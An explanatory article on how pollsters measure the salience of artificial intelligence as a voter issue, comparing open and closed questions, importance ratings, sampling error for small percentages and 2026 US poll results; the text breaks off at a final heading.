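# How Highly Voters Rank Artificial Intelligence as a Public Issue, by Country and Year

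## What it means for an issue to matter to voters

Issue salience is the weight that people give to one public issue compared with others. The word comes from research on elections, where it meant the importance a voter attaches to an issue when judging candidates (Wlezien 2003, *On the Salience of Political Issues*). Pollsters usually estimate it by asking people which problem facing their country matters most. George Gallup, founder of the polling firm Gallup, first asked Americans that question about 90 years ago, according to Gallup's *Economic Anxiety Is a Global Problem*. Many people answered with foreign affairs in the years after the Second World War, and mentions of the economy rose steeply during the 1970s.

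Artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is new to these polls. Large shares of the public tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few people name it when asked for the country's biggest problem. The same person can give both answers because the two questions measure different things.

### Concern about AI

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about AI directly. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, has tracked it in the United States since 2021. Pew asks adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in everyday life: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both in equal measure. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the whole series, in per cent of US adults:

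| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew's 2021 question was longer and described AI programs as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do. The change in wording does not explain the rise, because Pew had already adopted the present wording by December 2022, when the figure was still 38% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Since 2023 the share has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be due to chance. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), majorities also thought AI was advancing too quickly, and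 more adults expected it to have a negative effect on society than a positive one.

These measures record how people feel about AI, without comparing it with other issues. People answering Pew's yearly question choose between reactions to AI and never have to weigh it against rent, war or hospital waiting times. Someone who thinks about AI twice a year with mild distaste can give the same answer as someone who loses sleep over it.

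A July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) shows how much concern about an issue can differ from its salience. Pew randomly split 3,554 adults into two halves. One half rated their concern about each issue on a list of economic issues; 49% were "very concerned" about the role of AI in the economy and another 31% were "somewhat concerned". The other half named, in their own words, the one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about, and 2% gave an answer that Pew classed as "Tech/AI". Because the split was random, the gap between 80% and 2% is almost entirely due to the different questions.

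The comparison is limited because the issue a person wants candidates to discuss is close to, but not quite the same as, the issue that person thinks most important. Also, 27% of the second half named no issue.

### Support for a policy, and votes

A poll on support for a policy, such as a law requiring AI developers to test their systems before release, measures whether people favour it but not how much the issue matters to them. In the United States, majorities back gun control and legal immigration reform, yet both have repeatedly failed to become law. Political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), attribute this partly to small groups of opponents for whom the issue is central.

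Willingness to vote on an issue is harder to measure, because people are bad at reporting their own reasons. If voters call an issue very important, the candidates' positions on it should count for more in their choice. Niemi and Bartels tested this in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, using questions that researchers had added to the National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of American voters, in a 1979 pilot and the 1980 election. They found no sign that voters gave extra weight to the issues they had rated as more important. The result covers one set of questions in one country more than forty years ago, but Kustov and Dennison report that researchers still doubt how well stated importance predicts votes. So if 5% of people in a poll call AI the top issue, that is not evidence that 5% of voters will choose a candidate because of it.

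### How pollsters ask

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words. Gallup (2026) asks Americans by telephone: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's staff then group similar replies into answer categories. In July 2026, 11% of people gave an answer in the category "High cost of living/Inflation." Gallup accepts more than one reply from each person, so the percentages for that month add up to 133.

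Ipsos, which runs a similar poll series in Britain, asks about an "issue", while Gallup asks about a "problem". For its *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), interviewers asked "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" and then invited people to add other important issues. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found the answers to the two versions "strikingly similar". They concluded that both mostly reflect how badly people think things are going, and that a good measure of importance itself "remains elusive".

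In a closed list, people choose from issues that the pollster supplies. In *Most important issues facing the US*, a weekly poll, YouGov asks registered voters "Which of these is the most important issue for you?" Each person picks one issue, and the words "for you" invite a more personal answer than a question about the country does. People can pick AI from such a list only if the pollster has included it. Pew gave half of its July sample a list of five issues that did not include AI, so anyone who wanted to name it had to choose "Other" and type it in.

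In an importance rating, voters judge each issue separately. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters surveyed by Pew in October 2026 called the economy "very important to their vote in the 2026 congressional elections". Voters can also call healthcare, crime and AI very important, so a dozen issues can all score above 50%. Kustov and Dennison see this as the method's main weakness, because a person can rate everything as very important, while psychologists find that people can think hard about only a handful of issues at a time.

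In Pew's July survey, people rated their concern about each item separately, as they would in an importance rating. But someone can be very worried about something that would never sway their vote, so it helps to check whether a pollster asked about concern or importance before comparing percentages.

### Who answers

A sample is the group of people a pollster interviews to represent the whole population. Gallup reached 1,200 adults in July 2026 by dialling random telephone numbers. Of these, 704 were 55 or older and only 205 were under 35, which is far from the country's actual age mix. Gallup corrects for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented people more and those of over-represented people less until the sample matches official population figures on age, sex, race, education and several other traits. After weighting, the older group counted as 484 people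 and the younger as 311.

Gallup's margin of error was plus or minus 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. This means that if Gallup repeated the poll many times, about 95 in every 100 results would fall within 4 points of the figure it would get by interviewing everybody. A simple random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of just under 3 points, but Gallup's was larger because it weighted its results heavily. The margin covers only chance differences in who gets interviewed, not errors caused by a badly worded question.

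A registered voter is someone on the official list of people entitled to vote. Some American pollsters report results for all adults and others for registered voters, and the two can differ a little. In Pew's July survey, 27% of all adults named an economic issue, compared with 29% of registered voters, who made up 2,779 of the 3,554 people surveyed.

### Why politicians and campaigners watch salience

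Wlezien argues that voters pay closer attention to what politicians do on the issues they care about, and that politicians who want to keep their seats attend more closely to public opinion on those issues. Governments and legislators therefore have an interest in knowing which issues these are. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff in the US Congress to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections, and 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

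Parties also care which issues are on voters' minds because voters believe that one party handles certain issues better than its rival, and that party gains when those issues are prominent. Political scientists call this issue ownership. Republicans have long stressed national security for this reason, and Democrats social welfare. After asking about the country's top problem, Gallup asks which party would handle it better. Gallup has answers for 19 presidential elections since 1948, and the party rated better won 17 of them. The parties tied in 1980, and the party rated better lost in 1948.

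That record may overstate the influence of issues, because people who already prefer a party tend to credit it with the better answer to whatever problem they name.

Neither major American party has a clear advantage on AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports which party adults agreed with on twelve policy areas. On AI, 23% chose the Republicans, 22% the Democrats and 51% neither. That was the highest share for "neither" in any area, followed by 33% on the budget deficit. A party strategist could see these figures as an opportunity or as a reason to avoid the issue.

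The national percentage of voters who consider an issue important may matter less to campaigners than who those voters are. Political scientists call a group of citizens who care intensely about one subject an issue public. Its members are more likely to vote, write to their representatives, protest and give money, and a few per cent of the electorate acting this way can have more influence than a large majority with a mild opinion.

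### How a worried country can leave AI off its list

Wlezien's account of what people do when they name a top problem goes a long way towards explaining the low numbers for AI. He starts from a standard model of voting, in which a voter likes a politician less the further that politician stands from what the voter wants. For a single voter, and leaving out a term for random influences, it comes to

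*U = a + B × Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|*

where *U* is how much the voter likes the politician, *a* is a constant, *Sⱼ* is what the voter wants on issue *j*, *Qⱼ* is the politician's position on it, and *B* is a negative number, so that distance lowers the score. The weights *bⱼ* add up to 1 across all issues. They are the importance of each issue to that voter, which is salience in the strict sense.

*Qⱼ* is the policy or the conditions the country actually has. The distance |*Sⱼ* − *Qⱼ*| measures how much of a problem the issue is, so an issue can be a large problem of little importance, or an important matter that is going well. Wlezien defines an "important problem" as the product of weight and distance, and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

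Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5, healthcare 0.3 and AI 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates the distance between what she wants and what she sees as 6 for the economy, 5 for healthcare and 9 for AI. Multiplying each weight by its distance gives 3.0, 1.5 and 1.8, so she answers "the economy" even though she is unhappiest about AI. If the economy then improves and her distance on it shrinks to 3, its product falls to 1.5 and AI becomes her answer, although her opinion of AI has not changed.

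Wlezien checked the idea against Gallup's American results for 1973 to 2000. Mentions of the economy rose when the leading economic indicators got worse, and mentions of foreign affairs rose as Americans' dislike of Russia grew. The test is rough because those two indicators stand in for how bad people thought things were, and Wlezien had no direct measure of importance to compare them with. Still, it supports the view that much of any movement in these polls reflects conditions rather than a change in what people value.

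AI competes with issues that worry more people. In Pew's July survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about AI, compared with 66% about the price of food and consumer goods and 69% about the cost of healthcare. Many of those who were very concerned about AI must have shared the other worries too, and a person with all three who can name only one will often choose an expense they face every month.

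Gallup's question also makes people less likely to name AI because it asks about problems facing the country "today", while much of the worry about AI is about the future. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Someone who has already lost work to AI may say "jobs", which the pollster will count under unemployment. Global warming had a similar problem. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports that only small numbers of Americans ever named global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem.

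## Choosing a survey question and reading small percentages

A pollster who wants to know where AI ranks has to decide whether people answer in their own words or pick from a list, and how many answers they may give. The question can be about today or the years ahead, and about the country or the respondent's own vote. In the United States in the autumn of 2026, the share of people who gave AI as an answer ranged from about 1% to 35%, depending on these choices.

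There is no true figure for how important voters find AI, whichever question a pollster asks. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, separate factual questions from the rest. A factual question, such as how many rooms a home has, has a correct answer for each person that a researcher could in theory check. Nobody can check what a person finds most important in the same way, so pollsters have to choose a question that suits the intended use of the answers.

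### An open question or a list

An open-ended question doesn't suggest answers, so a new worry can appear in the responses before any pollster has thought of listing it. But people name what comes to mind within a few seconds, and they guess what kind of answer the interviewer wants. As Schaeffer and Presser point out, people bring the habits of ordinary conversation into a survey interview.

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott measured the difference in an experiment published in *Science* in 1987. They randomly split a small national sample into two groups. One group of 171 people answered the usual open question about the most important problem facing the country. The other 178 heard a list of four problems that people seldom volunteered (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and were invited to name a different one if they preferred. In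 the open group, 2.4% (four people) named any of the four problems, compared with 60% in the list group. For the quality of public schools alone, the figures were 1.2% and 32%.

In a second experiment, closer to the subject of AI, Schuman and Scott asked about the most important events or changes of the previous fifty years or so. Only 1.4% volunteered the invention of the computer, but 29.9% chose it from a list of five. Many people who thought the computer mattered had apparently taken the open question to be about wars and assassinations. An open question can therefore restrict people too, because they answer within their own idea of what counts as an "event" or a "problem", which may not include a technology.

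How well AI does on a list of issues depends on what else the list contains. Schuman and Scott left inflation, unemployment and the other usual leaders off theirs. Puck (2026), a news site, published a July 2026 poll of American voters that listed AI with fifteen other issues, including the cost of living, immigration and healthcare. When voters had to choose the biggest issue facing the country, 2% chose AI and 29% the cost of living. AI does about as well on open questions. "Tech/AI" got 2% the same month when Pew asked an open question about what candidates should discuss. A pollster could get a high number for AI by listing it with three minor issues.

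Pollsters who use lists also have to consider the order of the issues, since people may favour whatever comes first. In Puck's poll, a computer shuffled the sixteen issues for each voter.

The difficulty with open questions is sorting the answers. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) says that one person sorted all the open-ended answers in its October 2026 poll. Napolitan News Service (2026) sorts its answers with a tool built on Google's Gemini, an AI model. The service asks voters both a list question and an open question, and economic issues come first in both. Sorting hardly matters for a large category, but when a dozen people mention an issue, a few decisions about whether "robots taking our jobs" is a technology answer or an employment answer could halve or double the figure.

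### One answer or several

Allowing a single answer forces people to choose, which is close to what ranking means, but it hides their other priorities. *Voters Say* reports a poll by America's New Majority Project, a political group, in which 26% of voters picked the cost of living or inflation as their top issue, while 57% put it among their top three.

If AI were a common second choice, a question that allows only one answer would badly understate how many voters rank it highly. Puck's poll asked voters for the biggest issue, then for the second biggest from those remaining. AI gained 2 points from the second question, for a combined 4%. Jobs and the economy gained 14 points and healthcare 8. Climate change and the environment, which also had 2% as a first choice, reached 6%. In the June poll that Puck published, AI also reached 4%, with 1% as first choice and 3% as second. Neither poll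 found a large group of voters who ranked AI just behind the cost of living.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), run by the news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asks about priorities in a yearly poll. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) describes the December 2025 poll, which let 1,146 adults name up to five issues for the government to work on in the coming year. Allowing five answers leaves room for lesser issues, and having people answer in their own words avoids suggesting any. The drawback is that a fifth answer, which may be an afterthought, counts as much as the first.

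An importance rating lets respondents call any number of issues important, so almost every issue scores well. Gallup (2018) found that before the 2018 midterm elections, majorities of registered voters called 11 of 12 issues extremely or very important to their vote, including climate change at 53%. Counting only "extremely important" answers gives more spread. In Gallup's October 2022 poll, 49% called the economy extremely important, compared with 42% for abortion, 40% for crime and 26% for climate change, the lowest of the seven issues tested.

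Ratings, unlike rankings, can be used to compare groups of voters. If a third of the sample calls an issue important, there are enough people to compare the young with the old or one party with the other, but twelve people are too few. However, rating levels also reflect political mood. In Gallup's October 2026 poll, Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. A party gap on a single issue may therefore only reflect that general difference.

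### Today or the years ahead

A question about "today" suits a reader who wants to know which problems press on a government now. It understates concern about problems that build slowly, as the low figures for global warming suggest. Yeager and colleagues tested a different question in three experiments within national surveys, two on the internet and one by telephone. Some people answered the traditional question, while others named the most serious problem "facing the world in the future if nothing is done to stop it".

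Jon Krosnick, who co-wrote that study, reported figures in the *New York Times* in 2010. On the traditional question, about 49% named the economy or unemployment, and 1% named the environment or global warming. On the new question, 25% named the environment or global warming, and 10% named the economy.

The change was large, but the new question differed in more than its time frame. It replaced the country with the world and "important" with "serious", and added the condition that nobody acts. That condition favours problems that grow if neglected over those that people expect to pass, such as a recession. AI would probably rank higher under the new wording for the same reason, particularly among people who expect it to destroy jobs over the next twenty years.

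It may be easy for people to say they worry about the distant future. Yeager and colleagues also asked whether people wanted anything done, and a large majority wanted the federal government to put substantial effort into such problems. This shows support for action, but not a willingness to put it ahead of something else. The polling firm Public First uses a milder version of the question, asking about the next five years.

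### The country or one's own vote

People asked about the country's problems tend to comment on how it is run. In Gallup's July 2026 poll, 28% of respondents named the government or poor leadership as the top problem, and 28% named an economic problem of any kind. In the same month, Ipsos asked registered voters to describe the main factors influencing their vote for Congress, and 54% mentioned the economy or high prices, according to *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (Ipsos, 2026). Both questions were open-ended. The polls differ in other ways, since Gallup interviews all adults by telephone, but a complaint about bad leadership fits a question about the country better than a question about how to vote.

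The vote question seems closer to what campaigners want, but an issue can decide someone's vote only if the candidates differ on it. Gallup builds this requirement into its rating question, which in 2024 asked how important the candidates' positions on each issue would be "in influencing your vote for president" (Gallup 2024). About half of American adults agree with neither party on AI, so a person could care a great deal about AI and truthfully say that it will not affect their vote.

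A third way to frame the question is to ask what the legislature should work on. AP-NORC did this in October 2026, and Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, report that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be among the highest priorities for the next Congress. Roughly 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war with Iran. This frame is the most useful for anyone interested in legislation, but it shares the weakness of every rating, which is that people can name many priorities.

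The way a question is framed greatly affects the result, even for an issue in the headlines every day, such as the war. In September, 7% of respondents to Gallup's poll named war in the Middle East as the country's top problem. In October, 47% of registered voters told Gallup that the situation in Iran was extremely important to their vote, and 64% of adults told AP-NORC that the war was among the most important issues for their vote. The figure was about 70% with the question about Congress.

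### Is a "problem" the same as something important?

Wlezien argued in *Electoral Studies* in 2005 that answers to the most-important-problem question mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think it is going. Someone who cares a great deal about national defence but thinks the country is well defended has little reason to name it.

One reply is to ask about an "issue" rather than a "problem." Jennings and Wlezien found that this hardly changes the answers, which is reassuring for anyone comparing Britain's series with Gallup's but doesn't answer the objection. Another reply is to have people rate importance directly, but Niemi and Bartels raised doubts about whether such ratings predict votes.

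The mixture is sometimes what a reader wants. A legislator deciding whether to spend a month on a bill has little reason to care about matters that voters value but are content with. For that purpose, the question is a good measure of pressure from voters, though it is a mistake to call the result "importance".

### Three American readings from the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, 1% of respondents to Gallup's monthly poll gave an answer that the firm classified as "Advancement of computers/technology", the closest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, and 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports these results and those of a Gallup poll of registered voters from 1 to 19 October.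 In that poll, 30% rated the construction of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, as extremely important to their vote for Congress.

| Poll | What people did | AI | Another issue in the same poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, September | Named the country's top problem in their own words | 1% (computers and technology) | 31% (any economic problem) |
| Puck, July | Picked the biggest issue from a list of 16 | 2% | 29% (cost of living) |
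| Puck, July | Picked the biggest and second biggest | 4% | 45% (cost of living) |
| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes | Said which issues were among the most important for their vote | 35% | 85% (economy) |
| Gallup, October, in EconoTimes | Rated each issue's importance to their vote | 30% (data-centre construction) | 47% (situation in Iran) |

These results are consistent with one another. Imagine a voter in Ohio who worries about groceries, her health insurance, the war and AI, roughly in that order. She tells Gallup that the top problem is prices. She can name all four to AP-NORC, so she is in the 35%. If a company also wants to build a data centre near her town, she may call its construction extremely important without thinking about AI, because she is worried about her electricity bill.

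The AP-NORC figures suggest that a great many voters are like her. EconoTimes lists five issues from the poll: the economy, the cost of living (84%), healthcare (69%), the war and AI. Their shares total 337%, so the average adult counted more than three of the five. Even if everyone who named technology to Gallup belonged to AP-NORC's 35%, only about one in 35 of that group would have put it first.

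Other issues' percentages also vary with the survey question. Healthcare got 3% in Gallup's September table and 69% in AP-NORC's poll, and the economy's share falls when people can choose only one issue. On election day, 3 November, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). AI stands out for its low rank, with the smallest share of the five issues in the AP-NORC results, 29 points below the war.

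The 30% who rate data centres extremely important may include people who want the construction jobs, so the figure does not measure opposition. Quinnipiac University measured that separately in late September, when 72% of 1,202 adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. On the same importance scale as the 30% figure, relations with Russia scored 31% in 2022 and the economy scored 52% in 2024, which puts data centres at about the level of a secondary election issue.

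Quinnipiac's poll also found that 91% considered guardrails on AI important, the highest AI figure of the season. Respondents were judging a precaution, and few people oppose precautions, so the figure measures their support for policies, not how highly they rank AI as an issue.

### How much a small percentage can bear

In Gallup's July sample of 1,200 people, 1% is 12 people. The published margin of error, plus or minus 4 points, isn't useful for a share this small, because it would give a range of minus 3% to 5%, and no share can be negative. Pollsters calculate that margin for shares near 50%, where sampling error is largest. For small shares, the margin is narrower and lopsided.

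A better method is to find all the true shares that would make 12 mentions unsurprising. If 0.6% of the population would name AI, a sample of 1,200 would include about 7 such people on average, and 12 would be near the upper edge of what chance produces. If 1.7% would name AI, the average would be about 21, and 12 would be near the lower edge. So the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.7%, before adjusting for weighting.

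Weighting widens the confidence interval. Dividing the sample size by a number called the design effect gives the effective sample, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. Marist's October poll had a design effect of 1.82, so its 1,289 registered voters gave an effective sample of about 708. Gallup's margin of error was 4 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of 1,200, which implies a design effect of about 2 and an effective sample of 600. With an effective sample of 600, the interval around 1% is about 0.5% to 2.2%.

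For some categories the loss could be worse. In Gallup's July sample, each adult under 35 counted as about one and a half people. If they were especially likely to name AI, as few as 8 of them could make up the 1%.

To tell a change from chance, a reader has to compare two such uncertain numbers. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each wave (each round of a repeated poll) is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

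where *p₁* and *p₂* are the true shares before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For a rise from 1% to 2% this comes to 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per wave. With Marist's design effect it is about 4,200, and with Gallup's about 4,600.

Gallup interviews roughly a quarter of that number each month. If the true share of people naming AI doubled from 1% to 2% between two of its polls, the difference would be statistically significant only about three times in ten. A lasting rise from 1% to 4% would nearly always be significant, because detecting it takes only about 420 people per poll, or 840 after allowing for weighting. Readers of Gallup's table can reasonably ignore a move between 1% and 2% and pay attention to 4%.

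Readers can detect smaller differences by pooling several months of polls. Four monthly polls of 1,200 people have a combined effective sample size of about 2,400, just enough to distinguish 1% from 2% when compared with another four. But pooling also hides short bursts of attention.

Rounding can also exaggerate or hide changes in small percentages. Gallup prints whole numbers and marks anything under 0.5% with an asterisk. The category for computers and technology had an asterisk in July and 1% in August. In a sample of 1,200, that change can come from one more person naming the category, which raises the count from five to six. A printed 1% covers anywhere from 6 to 17 people, so the count could also nearly triple without changing the table.

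Rank is even less reliable. In September, 18 of Gallup's 48 named categories had 2% or more, and 16 were tied at 1%, including crime, education, taxes, abortion and technology. Technology could therefore have ranked anywhere from 19th to 34th. With so many categories, one or two will also appear to jump in any month by chance, and journalists looking for a story may report those jumps as real changes.

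Sampling error matters less for larger percentages. AP-NORC's margin of 3.9 points puts its 35% for AI between about 31% and 39%, well below the 64% for the war. For ratings, it helps to check how many people answered each item, because pollsters often split a long list between two halves of the sample. Gallup did this for 18 of the 22 issues it tested in 2024. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults by Ipsos (2026) for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, the margin was 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 for questions asked of half of it.

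### Traps in comparing polls

Most mistakes in this area have little to do with statistics. These are the ones most likely to mislead a reader who is looking for AI:

- Broad answer categories. Gallup's category covers any complaint about computers or technology, including ones that have nothing to do with AI. Grouping also decides which issue comes first. In September the government and poor leadership, at 30%, was by far the largest single category in Gallup's table, well ahead of inflation at 13%, but all the economic categories together reached 31%. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) took its headline from a Gallup survey of 107 countries, and a headline of that kind depends on how the pollster groups the answers.

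- Lists without AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) gives the issues that likely voters called most important, from the economy at 48% down to energy policy at 1%. AI is not among the eight issues reported, which is no evidence that nobody cared about it.

- Small answers that the pollster leaves out of a chart. Pew Research Center (2026) charted only the answers that at least 4% of registered voters gave to its July question about campaign topics, so the 2% for "Tech/AI" appears only in the full results.

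- AI worries that the pollster counts under jobs. The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. Some of them may well answer "jobs" when Gallup calls. But this cannot hide very much, because only 1% of people named unemployment or jobs in September. Moving every one of them into the technology category would bring it to about 2%.

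- Changed wording. Until June 2025 YouGov first had people rate the importance of every issue and then choose among those they had rated equally high. Since then it has shown the whole list at once. A voter who rated the economy above AI never had the chance to choose AI under the old method, so a step in the line at that date may come from the method. YouGov has also renamed some options, turning "Taxes" into "Taxes and government spending", for instance. Its weekly samples range from 627 to 4,082 registered voters, so 1% can mean 6 people or 41.

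- Two similar questions that look like one series. The tables that The Economist/YouGov (2026) published for 25–28 September include a "Most Important Problem" question. A week later The Economist/YouGov had "Most Important Issue" in its place.

- Earlier questions in the same interview. People who have just answered several questions about AI are more likely to think of it when an open question follows. The Economist/YouGov tables for 2–5 October list the open question third and start on AI at number 28, which is the safe order.

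- A change from telephone to internet. Ipsos warns that its comparisons with older ABC News and *Washington Post* telephone polls may reflect the change of method, for which it also reformatted the questions in January 2024.

- Polls that an interested group paid for. The sponsor chooses the question, and often which result to publish. A campaign for AI regulation could truthfully advertise AP-NORC's 35%, and an industry group could just as truthfully advertise Gallup's 1%. A week before the midterms, NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026) reported that data centres were not a major priority for registered voters in five battleground states. Anyone setting that beside Gallup's 30% needs to know who commissioned the survey, and whether voters rated data centres separately or had to choose them over the cost of living.

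## The record for the United States

About half a dozen American survey series help show how voters rank AI as an issue, though most became useful for this only in 2026. Pollsters word the question and recruit respondents differently, so joining their results into one trend line would make a change in the question look like a change in opinion.

### Before ChatGPT

In June 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage each of thirteen problems that AI might cause, such as invasions of privacy, cyberattacks, job losses and fake content online. The average rating for every problem fell between "somewhat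 important" and "very important".

Zhang and Dafoe asked only about AI problems, so their survey does not show how AI ranks against issues such as healthcare or taxes. It is still a useful baseline because Americans already rated these problems as important when hardly any of them had used a chatbot. A high importance rating in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that ChatGPT changed anyone's priorities.

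### What people volunteer

In the first nine months of 2026, Gallup's technology category never rose above 1%. It stood at 1% in April, August and September and below 0.5% in the other six months. The monthly table that Gallup published in July allows a comparison with other answers to the same question, in per cent of US adults:

| Answer category | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
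| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 |
| Environment/Pollution/Climate change | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment/Jobs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| High cost of living/Inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

The share of Americans naming war in the Middle East in response to Gallup's question rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, and the share naming immigration doubled between January and February. A new worry can therefore show up in the answers within weeks. Technology had no similar rise, even though AI was in the news all year. The share naming jobs did not rise either, so that category was not recording a growing number of people worried about losing work to AI.

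The printed figures are rounded, but they still limit how many people could have given a technology answer. Technology had at least an asterisk every month, so at least one person named it in each poll. If each of the nine polls reached about 1,200 adults, as July's did, then between 24 and 81 of some 10,800 people named it, or between 0.2% and 0.8%. The 1% in both August and September could be the start of a rise, but chance could easily produce two such months.

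Most people give Gallup only one or two problems. The yearly AP-NORC poll, which accepts up to five, asks about problems facing "the United States and the world today". In December 2025 the ten most common answers were:

| Issue | Share naming it, Dec 2025 (%) | Dec 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 44 | 47 |
| Economy (general mentions) | 22 | 30 |
| Healthcare reform | 21 | 17 |
| Personal finances/cost of living | 18 | 8 |
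| Inflation | 17 | 29 |
| Housing costs | 17 | 14 |
| Education/student debt | 16 | 16 |
| Poverty/hunger/homelessness | 14 | 11 |
| Unemployment/jobs | 14 | 11 |
| Taxes | 13 | 11 |

AI is not among the answers listed, so fewer than about 13% of respondents can have named it, even though each could give five answers. The share was probably well below 13%, because AP-NORC also discusses several smaller answers in its report, down to the 3% who mentioned gridlock, bipartisanship or the government shutdown, but not AI.

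A problem that builds slowly can get many more mentions when a poll allows five answers. In AP-NORC's December 2025 poll, which did, 12% of respondents named the environment, compared with less than 0.5% in Gallup's poll a month later. In the AP-NORC poll, a smaller share named AI than the environment.

An issue's share can also change a lot in this series. Abortion and women's rights were at 2% in 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in its *Dobbs* decision, then at 16% in December 2024 and 4% a year later. "Inflation" fell by 12 points in 2025 while "cost of living" rose by 10, which probably reflects a change in people's wording more than in their concerns. The AI tool Canvs AI sorted the answers and a human coder checked them, but no coder can tell whether two phrases mean the same thing to the person using them. Answers about AI are hard to group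 for the same reason, since one person may say "AI", another "tech companies" and a third "automation".

The December 2025 AP-NORC poll is now a year old. If AP-NORC keeps to its schedule, its next poll will be the first since data centres became an election issue.

Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports answers to the July 2026 open question about what candidates for Congress should discuss. Among registered voters, 15% named the cost of living, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% the economy in general, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. Taxes, foreign policy and Donald Trump got 4% each. "Tech/AI" got 2%, which put it ninth at best. AI did better here than in Gallup's poll for the same month, perhaps because of the question. Someone who does not regard AI as the country's biggest problem may still want to know what a candidate would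 do about it. About 1,800 people answered, so 2% is roughly 35 people.

### Lists that added AI late

Some pollsters left AI off their lists of issues until well into 2026. Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,002 likely voters on 19–23 February. Respondents chose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of fifteen that did not include AI, then the second biggest from the remaining fourteen. Cost of living led, with 23% choosing it first and 41% choosing it first or second, followed by political corruption (16% and 30%), the state of democracy (15% and 24%) and immigration (14% and 24%).

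The list of issues left out AI, so a voter who wanted to name it had to pick "something else", which got 3% of first choices and 4% combined. Those figures are the most AI could have received, and they also cover every other missing issue, including the war and foreign policy. The omission is odd because the same questionnaire later had a block of questions on AI, in which 65% agreed that government regulation of AI was necessary.

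The Puck polls of June and July asked the same two-step question but included AI as a sixteenth issue. Echelon Insights had labelled a set of questions in its February survey with Puck's name, so the polls appear to be one series that added AI between late February and June. AI's combined 4% in each Puck poll would have ranked eleventh in February, below taxes and the environment at 5% each and above race relations at 3%.

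Listing AI beside the cost of living and immigration therefore made little difference. A low share on this kind of list is better evidence of low priority than a low share on an open question, because the list reminds voters that AI is an option.

The other weekly closed list, YouGov's tracker, is harder to use for AI because YouGov's published notes do not give the date when AI was added. A missing figure for AI in an early wave could therefore mean either that no voter picked it or that YouGov did not offer it. Drawing a trend from this series requires first checking the list of options in each wave's detailed tables.

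### Blue Rose Research's ranking

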